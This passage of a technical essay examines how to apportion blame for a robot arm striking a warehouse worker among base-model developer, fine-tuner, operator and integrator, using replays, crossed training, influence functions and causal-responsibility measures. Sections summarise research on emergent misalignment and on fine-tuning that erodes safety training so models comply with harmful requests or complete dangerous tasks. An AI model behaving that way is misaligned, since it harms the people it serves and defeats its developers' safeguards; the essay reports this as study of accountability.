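The intervals use Wilson's formula, (p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N) with z = 1.96, because the simple standard error is unreliable for a count as low as 6.

Replacing both the fine-tune and the prompt prevents nine out of ten contacts, lowering the contact rate by 27 percentage points (95% interval about 20 to 34). An investigator who changed one layer at a time would see only the second and third rows and wrongly conclude that neither layer made any difference. The fine-tuner and the operator would each have an accurate test result in their favour.

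Either the fine-tune or the prompt was enough on its own to keep the arm moving. With a better fine-tune, the arm kept moving because the prompt still ordered it not to pause. With a neutral prompt, the model still moved the arm as in the fast demonstrations. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough to produce an outcome, so removing only one changes nothing. With both reference versions in place there are 6 contacts, and restoring either the real fine-tune or the real prompt raises the number to about 60.

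Even without the pair, "no difference" would have been too strong a conclusion. With 200 runs in each setting, the margin of error for the difference between two rates near 30% is about 9 percentage points either way, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. Using the same random seeds in both settings and comparing run by run will often narrow the margin.

Faults can also interact in real models. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) ran 2,500 simulated episodes on each of two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, with six kinds of visual fault, singly and in combination. They trained a system to estimate how much removing a fault would lower the risk of failure. For OpenVLA with altered lighting and a moved camera, correcting the light alone lowered the estimated risk by 0.04 and correcting the camera alone lowered it by 0.19. Correcting both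 lowered it by 0.86, close to the 0.85 reduction in the actual runs. For π0.5, the effects mostly added up, so investigators cannot know in advance whether two faults will interact.

General-purpose AI models did this job poorly. Sobolewski and colleagues gave several of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the same images with examples, and the models' errors were roughly three times as large when faults occurred together. The trained system can only assess faults that somebody labelled in its training data. Du and Chen also found a problem with changing one thing at a time. In their benchmark of accident structures, methods that removed a single command missed both commands when either alone was enough to cause the harm.

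With the real fine-tune and prompt still in place, restoring the controller's old limit prevented 54 of the 60 expected contacts, so the integrator's change was necessary for most of them. It was not the only cause, because the raised limit did little harm once both the fine-tune and the prompt had been replaced. The six contacts left in each test need not come from the same runs. Some may have happened because the worker stepped in too late for any robot to stop, and others may be due to the base model, which nobody has replaced yet.

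Replacing pairs of layers that include the controller will reveal little more about prevention, but investigators will need those results to calculate each layer's share. If three layers were each enough to cause contact, replacing any two would still leave the third, so it is worth replacing every layer at once early on. If contacts still stay at 30%, then probably either the cause lies outside the layers, for example in the layout of the aisle, or the reference versions are no better than the real ones.

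### Choosing the reference version

All of these counts depend on what the investigators substitute for the real layer. Suppose the reference prompt were "clear the aisle and stop whenever a person is near". That prompt might cut contacts sharply by itself, which would make the operator's wording look decisive. But the test would show only that a better instruction could have made up for the fast fine-tune, not whether the operator should have had to give one.

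The old speed limit is the choice least open to dispute, since it was a real setting that the integrator changed. The fine-tune is the most open to dispute, because the other companies will respond to the fine-tuner's point about the danger of filming by saying that the fine-tuner could have used dummies or slower movements.

Du and Chen held the causal facts of their cases fixed and changed only the standard of conduct applied to each party, and the finding of who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of the cases. A replay has the same problem, because its reference version depends on a judgment about what the company should have done. The companies should therefore propose their reference versions before anyone has seen the replay counts, and the investigators should run all the serious candidates. If the fine-tuner's version and the operator's version give different results, the court needs to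 see both.

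## Telling a base-model fault from a fine-tuning fault

The replays so far replaced the fine-tune, the prompt and the controller, but not the base model. Replacing the base is harder, because investigators cannot remove it and keep the fine-tune. Fine-tuning starts from the base weights θ₀ and adds a change Δ, and the robot runs on the sum, θ₀ + Δ. Anyone who holds the base and fine-tuned weights can find Δ by subtraction, but this does not separate the developer's work from the fine-tuner's, because training calculates Δ from how the base responds to each demonstration. The same demonstrations would produce a different Δ on another base.

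Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat the output of a customised model as the joint work of developer and customiser. They also suggest that it is reasonable to attribute a fault to the customisation if a saved copy of the base model behaves well under standard conditions. This is a sensible first check, but in the running case it could clear a developer whose model was necessary for the accident.

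Investigators can also train different base models on different datasets, compare the model before and after fine-tuning, or trace the movement back to particular training examples.

### Crossing base models with datasets

For the running case, investigators need a second model, base B, whose developer trained it to stop near people. They also need a dataset of careful demonstrations, with people in the aisle, to compare with the fast demonstrations from the accident. They fine-tune both bases on both datasets in the same way and run 200 replays of each combination. They use the neutral prompt, because the operator's wording would hide the effect of the dataset, and keep the speed limit raised so that enough contacts occur to measure.

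| Contact rate | Accident dataset | Careful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Base A (the one in the robot) | 30% | 3% |
| Base B | 3% | 3% |

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the dataset depends on the base:

(30 − 3) − (3 − 3) = 27 percentage points.

With 200 replays per combination, its 95% interval runs from about 19 to 35 points.

This 27-point increase requires both base A and the accident dataset, so investigators cannot attribute any part of it to either company alone. Starting from base B and the careful dataset, changing only the base or only the dataset adds no contacts. Starting from base A and the accident dataset, replacing either one removes the whole increase. If investigators attributed to each company everything that replacing its component would have prevented, they would assign 54 points for an increase of 27. To divide the 27 points, they would need a rule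 that the test cannot provide.

With these results, it can truthfully be shown by the developer that base A is safe after careful fine-tuning, and by the fine-tuner that its demonstrations are safe on base B. The cause would have been clearer if base B had also reached 30% with the accident dataset, because the dataset would then have raised contacts on both bases. If base A had reached 30% with both datasets, and base B 3% with both, the base would have explained the difference.

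*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. It paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. Two models, VLA-Adapter and π0, were fine-tuned either on safe demonstrations alone or on a mixture that included refusals of dangerous instructions. Adding refusals cut the rate of completed dangerous tasks from 22% to 1% for VLA-Adapter and from 33% to 4% for π0. These drops of 21 and 29 points put the interaction between model and data at only 8 points, so the choice of data accounts for most of the reduction in both models. Some of the 8 points may come from the training method, because Chen and colleagues retrained all of π0's weights but used a lighter method for VLA-Adapter.

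The choice of base model can matter more. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one recipe to turn nine vision-language models into robot models and tested them in simulation. KosMos-2 came last on one benchmark, completing an average of 3.1 out of 5 consecutive tasks, and first on another, with a 60.4% success rate. The benchmarks differed in both training data and test tasks, so either could explain the change in ranking. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three base models on real robots. Gemma 4 did well on structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 folded any shirts.

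*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) changed only the base weights and kept the later training the same. It attributed gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points to the base alone. That attribution is fair for the datasets it used, but if the base and dataset interact, the improvement could disappear on different data.

### Which base, how many runs, and what else changed

Researchers have run much larger crossed tests on language models to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored the change in behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour). The average score was 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

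Because the range is so wide, the choice of base B could decide a dispute. A fine-tuner would want a comparison with a model like Qwen3.8-27B, on which almost any dataset looks harmless, while a developer would prefer one like Ministral. Domingues and colleagues also suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because their fine-tuning method reached the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Investigators should therefore check that training on the accident dataset has taught base B to clear the aisle, because a model that learned nothing from the fast demonstrations would be poor evidence that they were safe.

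One training run per combination is too few. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once because of the cost, and Domingues and colleagues did the same. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. The insecure code made only two models misaligned both times and three more misaligned once. The interval of 19 to 35 points in the running case accounts for chance variation in the replays but not in the training, so investigators should repeat all four fine-tunes several times. If new fine-tunes of base A on the accident dataset rarely hit anyone, something about the original training run was probably the cause.

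When the fine-tuner stopped training can also matter. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still behaving well on other subjects, but it then deteriorated sharply. The same base model and data can therefore produce an acceptable or a dangerous model, depending on when the fine-tuner chooses to stop.

The two datasets should also differ only in the feature being tested. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Others had reported rapid recovery after a little corrective training, but this effect largely disappeared once the study controlled for response length. In the warehouse, demonstrations with people in the aisle will probably also be slower than those without. If they are, the test cannot show whether the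 missing people or the high speed made the accident dataset dangerous. Fast demonstrations with dummies would help to separate the two causes.

### How fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour

Base A had never learned to stop near people, so fine-tuning could not have removed that behavior. The dispute would be harder to resolve if the developer had trained the model to stop and fine-tuning had undone it. The developer could then point to its safety training, and the fine-tuner could point to fine-tuning demonstrations in which nothing dangerous happened.

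Fine-tuning on harmless data can make language models comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark complied with more than half after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with the safety training only lowered one model's rate from 83% to 54.2%. A fine-tuner could not rely on screening its data either, because such examples pass the filters that catch harmful ones, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. According to that paper's survey of earlier research, one reason safety training is fragile is that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights.

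The loss of safety can be larger when the model works with images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained the small vision-language model Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about faces. When only 10% of the training data contained harmful answers, the model's misalignment score on unrelated image questions rose from 1 to 39 out of 100. When all of it did, the score was 71 on questions with images but 41 on questions in text alone. A company that tested its robot's model only in text could miss much of the misalignment.

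For robots, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' trials with a real arm. After fine-tuning on safe tasks alone, π0 completed 39.6% of the dangerous ones on average. It completed one of these, a handover to a mannequin standing in for a baby, in 82 of 100 trials. When the training data included refusals, the average fell to 0.4%, and success on the safe tasks stayed about the same. These trials do not show whether π0 lost safety knowledge or never had any. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses such knowledge, partly because a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, recognised many of the hazards when they used it as a judge. But π0 is built on a different model, PaliGemma.

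Some loss of general ability seems common in robot fine-tuning and may be avoidable. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that learning to produce actions often weakens a vision-language model's reasoning and understanding. Its method expresses actions in a form closer to the model's original training, so fine-tuning changes the weights much less. More than 800 real-robot trials and tests of visual question answering indicate that the model kept its core abilities. The existence of such methods could count against a fine-tuner that used a more destructive one, although preserving general understanding does not guarantee that a robot will stop for people.

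### Comparing the model before and after

Investigators who have the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can give the two models the same input and compare their internal activity. At a given layer, the difference is δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base), where h is the list of numbers that the layer produces.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged this difference over the opening words of 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The method could help if a fine-tuner has deleted its demonstrations. But all 33 models in the study were language models, and nobody knows whether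 fine-tuning a robot on fast arm movements would leave such readable traces. Failing to find a trace also proves little, because mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning removed most of it.

A crosscoder gives more detail by learning a shared dictionary of concepts from the activity of both models. It can indicate which concepts belong to the base, the fine-tuned model or both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a crosscoder can label a concept as new in the fine-tuned model when the base already had it. In a dispute, that error would wrongly count against the fine-tuner. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), earlier crosscoders were also not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to separately trained models, such as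 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A similar comparison of bases A and B might help explain why the same demonstrations affected them so differently.

All before-and-after comparisons are biased in that they reveal only what fine-tuning changed. Base A lacked training in stopping near people both before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison misses it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) avoids this bias by examining the base itself. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards, which suggests that the base partly determines the outcome. This is weaker evidence than a crossed test, because it does not show that changing the base would have prevented the harm.

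### Tracing the movement to training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the model:

Ψ(ẑ, z) = −∇f(ẑ; θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ\*)

- z is a training example, such as one moment in a demonstration.
- ẑ is the situation under investigation, such as the moment before the arm struck the worker.
- θ\* stands for the weights after training.
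- ℓ(z; θ\*) is the loss, which measures the model's error on the training example.
- f(ẑ; θ\*) is the behaviour of interest, for instance the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded movement.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each weight changes slightly.
- ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
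- H is the Hessian, H = (1/n) Σ ∇²ℓ(zᵢ; θ\*), where n is the number of training examples, zᵢ is the i-th of them and ∇² takes second derivatives. It describes how the average loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the loss gives the example's pull on the weights. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ gives how far and in which direction the weights would move if the example counted slightly more in training. The gradient of f then converts that shift into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that counting the example more heavily would have made the harmful movement more likely. Removing the example changes f by roughly −Ψ/n.

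The formula requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian (*TUCO*, 2026). It also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss. Large networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, so researchers approximate the Hessian.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to robots, where success depends on a long series of movements. It adds up the scores in each trial, multiplies the sum by +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, and averages over the trials. In one test, a real robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf. It often pulled horizontally even with another book stacked on top, because horizontal pulls in the training data mostly came with a white background. Removing the demonstrations with the worst scores raised success from 44% to 84%. In another test, the robot always slid a bin that it should have picked up, and choosing the demonstrations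 by score raised success from 0% to between 84% and 88%. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, but improvements this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Those were small models trained for one task. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for π0, which has billions of parameters, by cutting it from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. On six real-robot tasks, training on the best-scoring two thirds of the demonstrations gave 68% success, compared with 60% when training on all of them. With 150 trials per setting, chance could explain that difference. But training on a random two thirds gave only 50%, so the scores contained useful information.

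Investigators should test such scores on a known fault before relying on them in a dispute. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) mixes a few bad examples into many good ones and checks whether the method ranks the bad ones highest. Investigators could do the same with the warehouse demonstrations.

Even accurate scores can mislead investigators about which company was at fault. If they have only the fine-tuner's data, one of the fine-tuner's examples will get the highest score, however much the base model contributed. In the running case, part of the fault was also that people were missing from the demonstrations, so the files contain no example of them to score. Agia and colleagues' version can estimate the effect of adding an example, so investigators could score new demonstrations that include dummies. Its main weakness is that it ignores interactions between demonstrations.

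*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies a related calculation to whole stages of training, estimating how the model would have behaved without one stage's updates. The estimates correlated with the results of retraining without the stage at 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model that detects abusive comments, and at 0.55 to 0.84 for a model that judges hair colour in photographs. The method needs gradients and optimiser states saved during training. Its possible error grows exponentially with the number of later steps, so it is least reliable for early stages, such as the base model's training. It also adds up the effects of single steps, so it would miss an interaction like the 27-point one.

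### What an outsider can test

An injured worker's expert will rarely have everything these methods need.

| Test | Base and fine-tuned weights | Hosted model | Neither weights nor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed training | Yes, with the demonstrations | Only if the developer allows fine-tuning and still runs the old version | No |
| Comparing internal activity | Yes | No | No |
| Influence functions | Yes, with the training data | No | No |
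| Trials with the robot and a dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With open weights, the expert can download the base model and copy the fine-tuned version from the robot, but must still get the demonstrations from the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner withholds them, the expert can film substitutes, but the fine-tuner can then blame any bad result on the substitutes.

If a hosted model's service offers fine-tuning, as Physical Intelligence's does, an expert with both datasets could run the two base A combinations there. Schreiber and Goldstein did something similar with OpenAI's GPT-4o and reproduced its emergent misalignment, but they could not see when it began because they had no access to the intermediate versions. Only the developer can compare the internal activity or calculate influence scores, so one party to the dispute controls the best tests. It would be better for a neutral expert to run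 them on the developer's machines.

Without weights or data, the expert can count how often the robot hits a dummy but cannot tell whether the base model or the fine-tuning is at fault. If another company sells a robot with the same base model and different fine-tuning, testing that robot may help, but the evidence is weak because the two robots probably also have different prompts and controllers.

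## Measuring each layer's share when several contributed

Replays and retraining show investigators what happens when they change a layer, but not how much of the accident to attribute to each layer. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for measuring these shares, but the tests give different results on the same facts.

In the running case, restoring the old speed limit cut the contact rate from 30% to 3%, and so did replacing both the fine-tune and the prompt, while replacing only one of those two changed nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, count 30% as a collision and 3% as none. Let C, F and P stand for the controller, the fine-tune and the prompt, with the value 1 for the real layer and 0 for its reference version. The harm Y is then

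Y = min(C, max(F, P)).

So the robot hits the worker (Y = 1) if the controller has the raised limit and the fine-tune, the prompt or both are the real versions. The base model is not in the formula because its reference version, for now, is another general model that nobody trained to stop near people, so swapping the two doesn't change whether the robot hits the worker.

### The but-for test and the NESS test

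Under the but-for test, something is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Setting C to 0 makes Y 0, so the controller is a cause. Setting only F or only P to 0 leaves Y at 1, so by this test neither the fine-tune nor the prompt is a cause. The fine-tuner and the operator would both avoid responsibility because, given the controller, either one's fault was enough to produce the harm.

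The but-for test works better for groups than for individuals. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) assigns responsibility to coalitions as well as to individuals, using a condition that matches the but-for test exactly. Replacing both the fine-tune and the prompt prevents the harm, so the fine-tuner and the operator together are a cause. However, a court learns little from this about either company by itself.

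The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") was designed for such cases. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in detail from 1985. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes an event as a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together sufficient for the harm, but would not be sufficient without it. The controller and the fine-tune are sufficient together, but the controller alone is not, so the fine-tune is a cause. The prompt is a cause by the same reasoning, and the controller is a cause in both sets. The base model is not a cause, because every sufficient set remains sufficient when investigators swap the base model for its reference version.

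Halpern mainly objects that nobody has defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way, and that the set could also include her lack of immunity and the missing antidote.

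Replays partly solve this problem, because investigators can combine the raised limit and the real fine-tune with a neutral prompt and count the collisions. But collisions occur in about 60 of 200 runs, so the limit and fine-tune together are "sufficient" only for a 30% chance of a collision, and someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

In another of Halpern's examples, taken from Wright, one company discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first company could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the second company's 13 units are not a cause. They are a cause if the first company could have discharged 4 units, because those 4 would have caused injury only in combination with the 13. A speed limit is also adjustable, so investigators need to decide which limits the integrator could realistically have set before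 they can say what else was a cause.

### Halpern and Pearl's actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition replaces the vague word "sufficient" with equations like the one for Y. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out its three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the harm both happened.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a changed setting of some other factors, in which the harm disappears if the candidate cause does. With the candidate cause in place, the harm must still occur under this contingency, even if any of the factors that were not deliberately changed go back to their actual values.
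3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The fine-tune passes the test under the contingency of a neutral prompt. With P = 0 and C = 1, Y equals F, so the harm depends on the fine-tune. The prompt passes in the same way, and the controller passes without any contingency. The NESS test gives the same result.

The second half of condition 2 matters when one cause produces the harm before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, provided the equations record whose rock hit the bottle. The same pattern could occur in a warehouse if a second robot was about to hit the worker when the first one did.

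*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* questions this result. It compares Suzy and Billy to two assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing about each other, and doubts that only one of them should bear responsibility. It also objects that the definition can rely on a contingency in which Billy throws accurately and still misses, which is nobody's action. Still, knowing which machine made contact is useful to engineers deciding which robot to repair.

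### The degree of responsibility

So far the fine-tune, the prompt and the controller all count as causes, with no way to rank them. Chockler and Halpern score each cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the harm depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote is decisive and gets 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote became decisive, so each vote gets 1/6.

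In the running case, the controller is decisive without any other change, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. The fine-tune becomes decisive only after one other change, to the prompt, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2. The prompt's degree is also 1/2, and the base model's is 0.

These scores add up to 2 here, so they are not percentages of the harm. They also ignore the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that collapses under 1,000 pounds of garbage, of which one person dumped 900 pounds and another 100, and both people get the same score. One remedy they suggest is to assign each cause a weight, then divide that weight by the sum of itself and the weights of whatever else has to change. If investigators gave the fast demonstrations three times the weight of the operator's wording, the fine-tune would score 3/4 and the prompt 1/4. But nothing in the replays justifies choosing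 three rather than two or ten. Halpern also mentions a version that uses 1/2ᵏ and admits that the original formula is naive.

The score also takes no account of what a company knew. For that, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the party believed before it acted. Suppose the fine-tuner, when it delivered its work, saw a 10% chance that the integrator would raise the speed limit and, independently, a 20% chance that the operator would forbid pauses. With the limit raised, the fine-tune's degree is 1 if there is no such order and 1/2 if there is. The fine-tuner's degree of blame is therefore

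0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.09.

If the integrator had told the fine-tuner about the higher limit, the 0.1 would have become 1 and the blame would have risen to 0.9. A lawyer could argue that the fine-tuner should have asked, and Chockler and Halpern's formula works equally well with what a party ought to have known as with what it knew.

### The Shapley share

Dividing a sum of money requires shares that add up to the whole. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, provides such shares. To calculate it, an investigator starts with every layer in its reference version, puts the real layers back one at a time, and notes which one brings about the harm, then repeats this for every possible order.

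| Order in which the real layers go back | Layer that brings about the harm |
|---|---|
| Controller, fine-tune, prompt | Fine-tune |
| Controller, prompt, fine-tune | Prompt |
| Fine-tune, controller, prompt | Controller |
| Fine-tune, prompt, controller | Controller |
| Prompt, controller, fine-tune | Controller |
| Prompt, fine-tune, controller | Controller |

The controller's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the fine-tune and the prompt get 1/6 each. The base model gets 0, since putting it back never changes anything. The general formula is

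φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here φᵢ is the share of layer i and n is the number of layers. The sum runs over every set S of the other layers, and s is the number of layers in S. v(S) is the harm when the layers in S are real and the rest are reference versions. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before layer i.

A good mathematical argument supports this rule. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) requires that the individual shares add up to the group's blame, that renaming the parties does not change their shares, and that a party's share never shrinks when its contributions grow. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three requirements.

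The formula also works on the contact rates directly, without rounding each one to a collision or no collision. As Mu and Najib point out in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some earlier work with the Shapley value assumed that the same actions always lead to the same outcome, which is not true of a robot that starts from random numbers. Three layers give eight combinations, and the investigators have replayed five. They still need to replay the real fine-tune alone, the real prompt alone, and no real layer. If all three give a contact rate of 3%, the controller accounts for 18 of the 27 percentage points, and the fine-tune and the prompt for 4.5 each. The other 3 points remain with every reference version installed, so they belong to none of the three layers.

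With 200 runs per combination, the 95% interval is about 15 to 21 points for the controller's 18 points and about 1 to 8 for the fine-tune's 4.5. The fine-tune's share could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Companies disputing a small share should pay for more runs first.

Shapley shares also depend on how investigators count the layers. Suppose the integrator had weakened a distance limit as well as the speed limit, and restoring either one would have prevented the accident. The integrator's share is 5/6 if investigators count these as two causes, with 5/12 for each, but 2/3 if they count them as one controller fault. Now suppose the integrator had done its own fine-tuning, and investigators treat everything from one company as a single unit. The integrator's work is then enough to cause the harm by itself, so its share is 1 and the operator's falls from 1/6 to 0.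 It is hard to see why the operator's share should fall because the integrator chose not to hire a contractor. Calculating shares by layer and then adding up each company's layers avoids this problem, but the parties still have to agree on a list of layers.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports another objection, that the Shapley value may put more blame on whoever contributes more to the task. In a robot, that could easily be the base model. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that a responsibility score may rank causes correctly even if its numerical value means nothing. In the running case, the degrees of responsibility and the Shapley shares both rank the controller first, with the fine-tune and prompt tied for second, so that ranking is better supported than the exact fraction of 2/3.

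### What the reference base model should be

The base model has scored 0 in every test because its reference version would not have stopped near people either. The integrator could object that a competent developer would have trained the model to stop, and propose such a model as the reference instead. If that model would have stopped the arm whatever the fine-tune and the prompt, the formula becomes

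Y = min(B, C, max(F, P)),

where B is 1 for the real base model. The crossed training in the running case points this way, but it used a neutral prompt, so investigators would also have to test the safer base with the operator's order not to pause.

The four layers can be put back in 24 different orders. The fine-tune brings about the harm only when it comes after the base model and the controller but before the prompt, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. The prompt brings about the harm in another 2, when it comes third and the fine-tune comes last. The base model and the controller each bring about the harm in 10 of the remaining 20.

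| Test | Base model | Fine-tune | Prompt | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference base would not have stopped** | | | | |
| But-for | No | No | No | Yes |
| NESS; Halpern and Pearl | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| **Reference base would have stopped** | | | | |
| But-for | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NESS; Halpern and Pearl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
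| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

The developer's Shapley share rises from zero to 5/12, and every other company's share falls, only because investigators now think the developer should have supplied something different. They could also use no base model as the reference. The robot would then never have moved, so the developer would get 5/12 of this accident whatever it had done about safety.

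Halpern accepts that causation depends on the model people choose. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, most people would cite the drinking as the cause, while a road engineer might cite a bend that was too sharp. Halpern considers this an advantage of the definition because people can argue openly about which model describes the world better. For robots, much of that argument is about duty. Whether the developer of a general model should have trained it to stop near people depends on what the law and good practice required, which replays cannot determine.

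### How Audita separates causation from breach

Du and Chen's Audita, published in August 2026, treats duty and cause as separate questions. Each party signs every command it sends, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect the command should have. The system seals these messages in blocks, each containing a code calculated from the block before, so anyone can detect a later change or deletion. If a message is missing, Audita reports a range instead of a single score. For example, if two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm and someone deletes one from the record, the party that sent the other command gets a range from 1/2 to 1, because that command may have been the only cause.

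Audita next applies a "production gate", which checks whether each command's stated effect occurred and contributed to the harm. It excludes a command whose effect never occurred, for instance because someone had locked the motor. Audita then grades the remaining commands under a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which holds other factors at their actual values but allows a group to be a cause. The grade is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the smallest group whose removal prevents the harm, and |W| is the number of other events that must stay fixed. In the running case, the controller is a group of one and scores 1. The fine-tune and the prompt form a group of two and score 1/2 each, the same as in Chockler and Halpern's method.

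Audita reports a cause only after a replay without it has confirmed that the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin δ. With a hosted model, the measured fall must exceed

δ + 2√(ln(4/α)/2n),

where n is the number of replays in each setting and α is the accepted chance of a false report. With 200 replays and α = 5%, the second term is about 21 percentage points. The 27-point fall in the running case would therefore confirm a real reduction of only about 6 points. This is a very cautious standard, and most accident investigators would need far more than 200 runs to meet it with a useful margin.

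Finally, Audita compares each party's conduct with a list of registered duties, using only the messages that party sent and the inputs it received. It classes a party as culpable if the party both breached a duty and helped cause the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, Du and Chen had an attacker arrange events so that an innocent party's command became a cause of the harm. The innocent party's causal score was 1 every time, but Audita never classed it as culpable.

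In the running case, Audita would test the operator's command by removing it altogether. Without any order, the robot might never have entered the aisle, so the operator could score 1 instead of 1/2 just for giving the robot a job. Only the list of duties used in the duty check would distinguish a careless order from an ordinary one.

### How well Audita did in tests

Du and Chen tested Audita on failures by a group of language models solving school mathematics problems. One model planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked them. They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. In most of the accidents, a robot comes within half a metre of a person. The errors below measure how far the reported responsibility scores are from the true ones, so lower is better.

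| Method | Mathematics failures | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Audita, deployable version | 0.159 | Not reported |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Replay with one step changed at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model judging the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The deployable version does slightly better without the correct answers because it does not treat an honest mistake as a breach of duty.

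The comparison with the Shapley value is less convincing than it looks, because Du and Chen calculated the true scores the same way Audita calculates its own, using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility restricted to parties that had breached a duty. Shapley shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in the running case would therefore count as wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. The perfect CulpaBench result mostly confirms that the software follows its definitions. With the smallest of three language models, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita on the mathematics failures, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

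In the mathematics test, 138 of 145 failures had joint causes, usually a solver that made an error and a combining model that failed to correct it. A method that can name only one cause would miss at least one other in nearly every failure. But in the 42 real robot accidents that Du and Chen used to design CulpaBench, there were never two causes that were each sufficient. When several things had gone wrong, all of them had been necessary. The fine-tune and the prompt in the running case may therefore be an unusual combination, at least among older robots.

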